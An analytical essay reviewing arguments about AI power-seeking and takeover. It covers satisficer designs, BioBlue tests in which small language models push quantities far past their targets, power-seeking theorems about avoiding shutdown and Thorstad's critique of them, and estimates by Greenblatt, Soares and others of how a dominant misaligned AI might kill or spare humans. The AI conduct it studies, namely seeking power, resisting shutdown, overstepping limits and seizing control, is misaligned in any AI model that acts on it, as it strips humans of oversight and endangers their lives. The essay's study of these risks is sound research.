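Much of the dispute was about what "satisficer" means. An agent that wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is 10, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. An agent that values only the first 9 paperclips in any outcome would reject the gamble and make 9. But this agent is a maximizer with a bounded goal, so Bostrom's argument about checking applies to it.

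Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximizer would be good enough for a satisficer, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests. If buying a box of paperclips is also good enough, the agent has no preference between the two plans, and its behavior depends on how it breaks ties. It would normally buy the box if it favored the plan with the least effect on the world, but it might not if it favored the plan that took the least programming. One commenter suggested that a satisficer would make modest requests, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. Another pointed out that a satisficer could build a resource-gathering machine that kept running after the satisficer had met its goal.

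Armstrong had also tried to design an agent that would stay satisfied over time, but found that it could do so perversely. If its expected total must never fall below the target, the agent can blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches the target, because it then can't learn anything that would lower the expected total. Such an agent would be harmless to humans but of little use to its owners.

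How ambitious the target is probably matters more than any of these details. Many low-impact plans can produce ten paperclips, so a satisficer with that target has plenty of safe options. If its target is to end all disease within a year, the low-impact plans may all fall short, and the only plans that would work may require control of many laboratories.

### Language models with bounded goals

All of this assumes that the agent has the limited goal its designers intended. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would respect limits described in text. Each model attempted four tasks, with ten trials per task and 100 steps per trial. After every step, the model received its current state and reward.

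In two of the tasks, the models had to keep one or two quantities close to a target while random changes pushed them up and down. The researchers modeled this on homeostasis, such as the way a body regulates its temperature. The reward fell when a quantity was either too high or too low. Both models largely succeeded at regulating one quantity. With two, they often did well at first and then pushed one of the quantities far past its target.

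The most extreme log comes from GPT-4o mini. By step 28, one quantity was 287 units above its target. At step 31 the model added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and it continued this pattern with a few interruptions until it was adding 325 units at step 99. The quantity ended almost 11,000 units above its target. The other quantity stayed within about ten units of its target in the published rows, so the model hadn't sacrificed one to raise the other.

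Another task had diminishing returns. The model could distribute up to 10 units per step between two objectives and earned more reward for keeping them balanced. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, then gave everything to one objective from step 11 on, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. When the researchers added a hint about balance, both models did much better, though GPT-4o mini still finished one trial with 125 and 1,105.

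An agent with a linear goal would behave like this in the 100-resource model, but here the reward had diminishing returns. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train language models on a simple weighted sum of objectives, which can make it optimal to concentrate on one. They also suggest that the models were copying the pattern of their own recent actions. A rising series such as 15, 20, 25 fits the copying explanation well, since each addition lowered the reward. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

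In the remaining task, the models harvested food from a supply that regrew. One harvested too little, and the other took so much that it slowed the regrowth, though it never used up the supply. The paper reports that in the task with two targets, the models generally neglected the second quantity. A later post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, reports only that this happened sometimes.

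The paper gives selected logs of failures but no overall scores, so it doesn't show how common the failures were. More capable models have long since replaced the two it tested. The tests are still a useful warning that an AI can understand a limit, stay within it for dozens of steps and then go far beyond it. But they are poor evidence that language models seek large amounts of resources, because the runaway behavior gained the models nothing and took nothing from anyone else.

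### Do most goals lead an agent to seek power?

Even an AI with a modest goal would be dangerous if nearly every goal gave an AI a reason to gain power. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that resources, survival and similar means are useful for many different goals, so many different agents will pursue them. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad explains their theorems and argues that the theorems don't support the fear of catastrophe.

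In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and each step into the future multiplies the value of rewards by a discount rate γ, which is less than 1. The power of a state is

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\* − R].

V\* is the total discounted reward from following the best policy from that state. R is the reward of the state itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever it turns out to want.

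A small example shows the reasoning behind the theorems. A robot can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and choose which one to stay in. It discounts future rewards so little that only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 states, entering it would be best in 99% of cases.

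The theorem about actions generalizes this. Suppose that the futures available after one action include a copy of all the futures available after another, and that the agent can reach each set only through its respective action. Then, at any discount rate, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the action with more options as favor the other. Since shutdown usually leaves an agent with one state and no choices, most rearrangements favor avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

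Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theory beyond optimal agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). The small case also shows why settling for less than the maximum reward may not help. Suppose the robot is a satisficer that chooses at random among all the final states whose reward is above some target. If rewards are assigned to the states at random, shutdown has no advantage over the other two, so the satisficer chooses it a third of the time, as the maximizer does. The symmetry disappears if the satisficer breaks ties in favor of doing less, since shutting down is then a natural choice whenever its reward is above the target.

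### Wanting power and wanting enough of it to be dangerous

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Under this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some instrumental value so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Even if this is true, humans might survive, because people could lose all control over their future without dying.

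Evidence that AIs will be misaligned doesn't establish the stronger claim either. An AI that put slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world for that reason. An AI that wanted ever more tea-drinking would have a reason to keep people alive, though it might restrict what else they drink. Thorstad identifies two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to motivate a takeover. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI cares far too little about the disempowerment of humans. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs its concern about disempowering humans.

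Swamping depends on how much an AI values additional resources. Suppose an AI counts disempowering humans as a loss of 1. If each extra unit of resources is worth 0.001 to it, a takeover that yields more than 1,000 units outweighs the loss. If all the resources in the universe could never be worth more than 0.5 to it, no takeover can outweigh the loss. A satiable goal can thus protect humans from swamping at any level of power. It does not correct underweighting, so this protection holds only if the AI also gives enough weight to what happens to humans.

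Thorstad raises three further objections to the theorems:

- **They address a later step in the argument.** An AI that avoids shutdown is harder to stop if it is already trying to disempower people, but the theorems don't establish that it would try. An agent could also improve its position in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.
- **The result depends on how someone draws the states.** Replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most arrangements of rewards favor going there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same. In the second case, counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.
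- **Rearranged goals needn't be likely goals.** Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values gives a person who prefers robbery, but his upbringing didn't make the two equally likely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies the bad arrangements without making him more likely to be bad.

The Dreamland objection also applies to the 100-resource model, where dividing food into ten kinds changed the share of survivable goals. Anyone who argues by counting goals has to explain why their way of dividing up the possibilities matches what training produces.

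The example of the old lady is reassuring only to the extent that training instills values well. Thorstad is optimistic that it does, partly because language models show considerable moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power, and knowing what people value is different from valuing it. Thorstad has shown that the theorems can't provide a probability of catastrophe, but his own argument doesn't provide one either, because nobody has measured how often training or later drift produces goals that take a lot of resources to satisfy and include little concern for humans.

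The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what happens when an agent's desires are random. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but he argued that disempowering humans might remove options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. On this view, someone who predicts dangerous power-seeking has to assume something more specific about what the agent wants.

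In their replies to critics, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss Rory Svarc's objection that an AI might want some power, but not enough to kill for it. Svarc compares AIs to nation-states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but they note that peace between states also relies on deterrence, and humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

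They also doubt that an AI competing with humans for resources would stop at reducing humans to subsistence, since the same motive would seem to favor taking the rest. This is right if the AI's goal is linear in resources and gives humans no weight. It is doubtful if the goal has diminishing returns, because the last few units are worth much less to the AI than the first, so even a slight reason to leave them to humans could be enough to stop it.

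Cappelen and colleagues mainly answer that the argument for catastrophe becomes stronger with more assumptions about how people treat AIs. Developers might constantly replace an AI with better models, take the products of its labor and frustrate most of its goals. They estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that humans treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both are true. If these were 50%, 20% and 30%, for example, the risk would be 3%. A risk of a few percent is enough for their argument, because they regard instrumental convergence as one of several difficulties for alignment.

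Hostile conditions would especially weaken the safety benefit of satiable goals. An AI that wants ten paperclips has little to gain from fighting humans once it has ten, but it never reaches that point if its owners confiscate every paperclip it makes. As long as people keep it far from satisfied, it may have almost as much to gain from taking control as an AI that could never have enough.

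## A dominant AI that cares slightly about humans

Suppose a misaligned AI has taken control, and nobody can resist it, bargain with it or switch it off. Humans are then no longer protected by the risk that a fight could do the AI more harm than good. Their survival depends on what the AI wants and on whether anyone else gives it a reason to spare them. If it has no reason of either kind, they almost certainly die. Researchers disagree about what happens if it cares about them slightly.

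Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people in expectation. By takeover he means that AIs seize effectively all power while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and under no other human group's control. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic, as the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) suggests. Their short answer to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the book's online material, is "Not in the way that matters."

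### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives reasons why an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. The AI could burn plants and animals for energy to develop faster, and still use the Sun as well. If it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth freezes. Humans who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, might also build a rival to it. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this.

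He also considers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows. He answers that cows are still useful, whereas the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. An AI would also spare humans if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could make from the same matter.

Like Soares, Greenblatt expects everyone to die if an AI holds all power and has no motive to keep humans alive. He thinks the deaths would probably be a by-product of industry that boils the oceans or dismantles the biosphere for materials. The two disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent to humans, and about how much slight care would help.

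### The price of keeping humans alive

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so human bodies need roughly two parts in a quadrillion of its output. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach the whole Earth would take more, since Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) puts the Earth's share of sunlight at 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

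An AI that keeps humans alive probably loses the most from delay. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, and an AI that starts later can reach fewer of them. Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, put the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

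Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that sparing the Earth would take only a tiny share of a dominant AI's resources, but the AI would still have to want to spare it. He compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which is the same proportion, and observes that Arnault would say no.

### How the estimate reaches 25%

Greenblatt considers three ways people could die. The AI's industry could kill them, the AI could want to kill or drastically alter them, or the AI could kill them to seize or keep power.

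| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| Seizing or keeping power | 5%, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The figures for industrial expansion depend most on whether the AI cares at all. Greenblatt reaches them roughly as follows:

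1. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. The motivation could be its own, or it could come from outside parties that would reward it for sparing them.
2. If it has a small motivation, there is a 20% chance that this isn't enough. The chance that the motivation exists and is sufficient is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
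3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning more than one part in a thousand. That would probably overcome the usual obstacles, so he cuts the 20% to about 15%, and the combined chance rises to about 72%.
4. The AI might not want a fast industrial expansion in the first place, which raises the chance a little further, to about 75%.

In the remaining 25% of cases, a high fraction of people die, and he guesses that extinction accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points. Including the cases where fewer people die, industrial expansion kills about 30% of people in expectation.

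The three extinction figures add up to 24%, or 22.5% if the causes are independent, because more than one could occur in the same future. Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to just over half of everyone alive.

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85% estimate that the AI has at least a small reason to spare people. One reader who commented on the notes shared many of his intuitions but couldn't put this chance above 10–15%. If it were 15% and the other steps stayed the same, the AI would have sufficient motivation to spare people only about 13% of the time, and extinction would be by far the most likely outcome. Greenblatt gives no detailed argument for his figure because he ran out of time to write one.

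### When a slight concern is not enough

The 20% in the second step covers several ways that an AI could care a little about humans and still let them die. The simplest is impatience. An AI that values the distant future as much as the present would lose almost nothing by waiting a month. But if it values each year 1% less than the year before, waiting a month loses it about 0.08% of everything it hopes to achieve, which is over 800,000 times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate. To keep the loss below one part in a million, the AI could discount the future by no more than about 0.0012% a year. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from a distant future and has more reason to accept a deal from humans now.

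A race between AIs can make sparing humans a bigger sacrifice, even if all the AIs are patient. Suppose two equally powerful AIs are each doubling their factories every month. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, it ends up with half as many factories as its rival, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third, which is a third less than it would have had. If both pause, neither loses ground, so the danger comes from their failure to coordinate. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

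An AI that cares slightly about humans might also neglect them. People and organizations are very bad at acting on extremely small priorities, even when doing so would take few resources, because each one requires attention and planning. This may partly explain Arnault's refusal, since considering a request could take time worth more than $77 to him. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want humans to live, understand that it wanted this, and never act on it. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better able than people to act on tiny priorities.

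A slight concern for humans also does little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people may decide whether the AI wins. Greater AI power can make humans safer at this stage. Greenblatt expects a higher share of people to die if the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to be sure of success without killing. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter replied to Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence that even several AI guards for each person would need little energy compared with what people's bodies use.

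Power has this benefit only if the AI has some reason to spare people. If the AI is indifferent, extra power just removes whatever was stopping it from harming them.

### A small share or nothing

An AI could prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them and still be unwilling to give up anything to keep them. Similarly, a shopper may like blue pens slightly more than black ones but never pay an extra cent for blue. Greenblatt's estimate requires an AI that would give up a small amount of resources to keep humans alive. If the AI ranks some other use of every unit of resources above keeping humans alive, it will spend nothing on them despite its preference.

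Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is very different from giving it all human values at a low weight, so that the human values take effect once its other values are saturated. People who expect slight concern to lead to a slightly nice future are imagining the second case.

An invented example shows how much the form of the AI's concern for humans matters. The AI has 1 billion units of resources, and keeping humans alive takes 1 unit. In a larger universe, it has 1 trillion units. Because most of the loss comes from delay, keeping humans alive then takes 1,000 units, still a billionth of the total.

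| What the AI cares about | Given to humans, out of 1 billion | Given to humans, out of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A unit spent on humans is worth a millionth of a unit spent elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| Human survival is worth as much as 500 units | 1 | 0 |
| Human survival is worth a millionth of everything the AI has | 1 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic goal with a millionth of the weight on humans | 1,000 | 1 million |

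All four AIs would prefer humans to live if that required no sacrifice. The one with the logarithmic goal gives them the most because its returns diminish. But an AI that valued every further unit of resources as much as the last would behave like the one in the third row if it refused to kill for so small a proportional gain.

The 500-unit AI spares humans in the smaller universe and kills them in the larger one, although its attitude to them is the same in both. In the earlier model with 100 kinds of resource, a richer world made many goals safer, because people needed a fixed amount of food. But when sparing people delays the AI, it loses more from the delay the more it stands to gain overall.

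The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% gave an example of an AI with this kind of fixed concern. The AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and values the use of a star at 1,000, so it considers killing 8 billion people as bad as losing 8 million stars. The reader concluded that the AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive but give them little more than that.

Whether the AI would slow down to spare humans depends on how many stars it would lose by doing so. Suppose it could reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and the delay would put a billionth of those stars out of reach. That is a whole galaxy, or 12,500 times the most it would give up to spare everyone. It would kill everyone to avoid the delay, even though it regards each death as a loss. Humans would survive only if sparing them meant losing less than about one part in 12.5 trillion of the stars.

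Human behavior offers some support for a concern that grows with the amount at stake. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that most people and societies would spend much more than that on many different goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. This doesn't show what they would do if a trillionth were worth 100 million stars. Still, someone who refuses to kill strangers for money would presumably also refuse to do it for a galaxy, since the refusal doesn't depend on how much is offered. An AI that refused in the same way would be safe at any scale, but one that only compares total amounts of value might not be.

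### The cheapest thing that counts

Even if the AI is willing to give up some resources for humans, it has no reason to give up more than its concern requires. Suppose it wants humans to remain alive. Throughout history, living humans have had bodies and some freedom to run their own lives, so being alive has been a reliable sign of the rest. A strong optimizer can keep humans alive without preserving their bodies or their freedom. Extremal Goodhart therefore also applies to the concern that was supposed to save people.

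Leaving the Earth habitable would take the most resources of any option, though according to Greenblatt it would probably still take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boil would take less. Keeping them only as uploads, digital copies of their brains that run on computers, might take about a trillionth. Letting sunlight fall on the whole Earth uses over 200,000 times as much power as human bodies do, although shelters would also need power for air, heat and growing food.

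A less capable AI with the same concern might leave the Earth alone because it couldn't build the shelters or copy a brain. As its abilities grow, it finds ways to satisfy that concern with fewer resources.

The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for humans. In his reply to Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he compared such an AI to people who want to preserve nature and might, with enough power, eliminate the suffering of wild animals. What remained would not be the nature they set out to preserve. An AI that treated humanity this way would end up with an improved copy of us, which Soares counts as killing us.

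Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways to care a little about "free people getting what they want":

- The AI grants every wish within a small budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It holds society to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts all animals as people, more or less equally, and builds a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.
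- It copies everybody into a simulated world and leaves them there, and the first people to master that world rule it until the stars die.

They offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger. The examples give more reason to doubt a good future than to doubt survival. People could live for a very long time under the values of the 2020s, and the subjects of a digital dictator may count as alive. But the destructive wish kills everyone, and the paradise for worms may have no room for humans.

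Humans also benefit from needing so few of the AI's resources. If an AI would use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, leaving them on an intact Earth instead of copying them would take at most about another billionth. A slight preference for people as they are could be enough for the AI to do this, but a slight preference for altered people would be just as easy to satisfy. Christiano's general point is that when so few resources are at stake, even tiny preferences for or against human survival matter more than the resources. So for an AI with effectively unlimited power, a very small change in the direction of its goal can determine whether anyone lives.

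### Which of these outcomes count as survival

The 25% chance of extinction depends on how Greenblatt defines death. Some people count as dead even though their bodies are still alive, and some count as alive even though they no longer have bodies.

| Outcome | Under Greenblatt's definitions |
|---|---|
| People live on an intact Earth | Alive |
| People live in shelters after the AI has destroyed the biosphere | Alive |
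| The AI uploads people who agree, or who would accept it on reflection | Alive |
| The AI uploads people who would object even on reflection | Dead |
| Without informed consent, the AI turns people into extremely different people | Dead |
| The AI later simulates new humans with no real connection to those alive now | The new humans don't count as survivors |
| A few thousand people survive in a shelter and everyone else dies | Not extinction |

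Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. It excludes cases where people make an informed choice to stop existing or to become something very unlike humans. Greenblatt notes that people who count as alive under these definitions could be in a condition as bad as death or worse.

A shelter therefore meets the minimal standard of survival, and so does an upload if the uploaded person accepts the result. An AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would have caused extinction by that standard, even if billions of healthy human bodies remained.

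Other definitions would change the probabilities. A commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that if it did, it would kill everybody, for a 33% chance of extinction. The commenter later lowered the 50% to about 20%. These figures don't count cases where the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan but doesn't let human civilization continue. If that meant no more children, the last person would die well within 300 years as a result of the takeover, so it would presumably count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition.

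Greenblatt doesn't think the exact figure matters much. In his view, someone who came to expect 25% of people to die instead of 90% probably shouldn't act very differently, because the survivors would still have lost control of the future. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside were happy.

### Would training produce the right concern?

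Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to care slightly about everything its training data mentions. They suspect that humans are peculiar in picking up preferences so readily, perhaps in a way related to peer pressure and tribal life. If an AI did come to care in this way, they mostly wouldn't expect the concern to survive once the AI began to examine and modify itself. They also warn against treating an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time as 95% nice, since it may have many different reasons for acting that way. Soares had already written that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

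Christiano finds this much too confident. Preferences seem to form messily, and he sees many plausible ways for a mind to care a little about the civilization that created it. He could imagine lowering the chance of such concern to 50%, but not to 10%. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that training on human text may give an AI roughly the attitude that people would have towards an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't want that civilization to die out if saving it required almost no sacrifice. On this view, humans would most likely survive without ever regaining control.

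The reader who put the chance of slight concern at 10–15% also argued that it would take very successful alignment work to make an AI care about actual humans in a way that holds up under extreme optimization. Developers who could do that would probably have prevented the takeover, so a takeover is evidence that the AI lacks this concern. The strength of the evidence depends on how the concern arises. If it takes the same skill as making an AI obey them, developers will usually succeed at both or fail at both. But if it is an accidental effect of training on human text, an AI could have it and still take over, because caring enough to devote only a billionth of its resources to humans would hardly discourage it.
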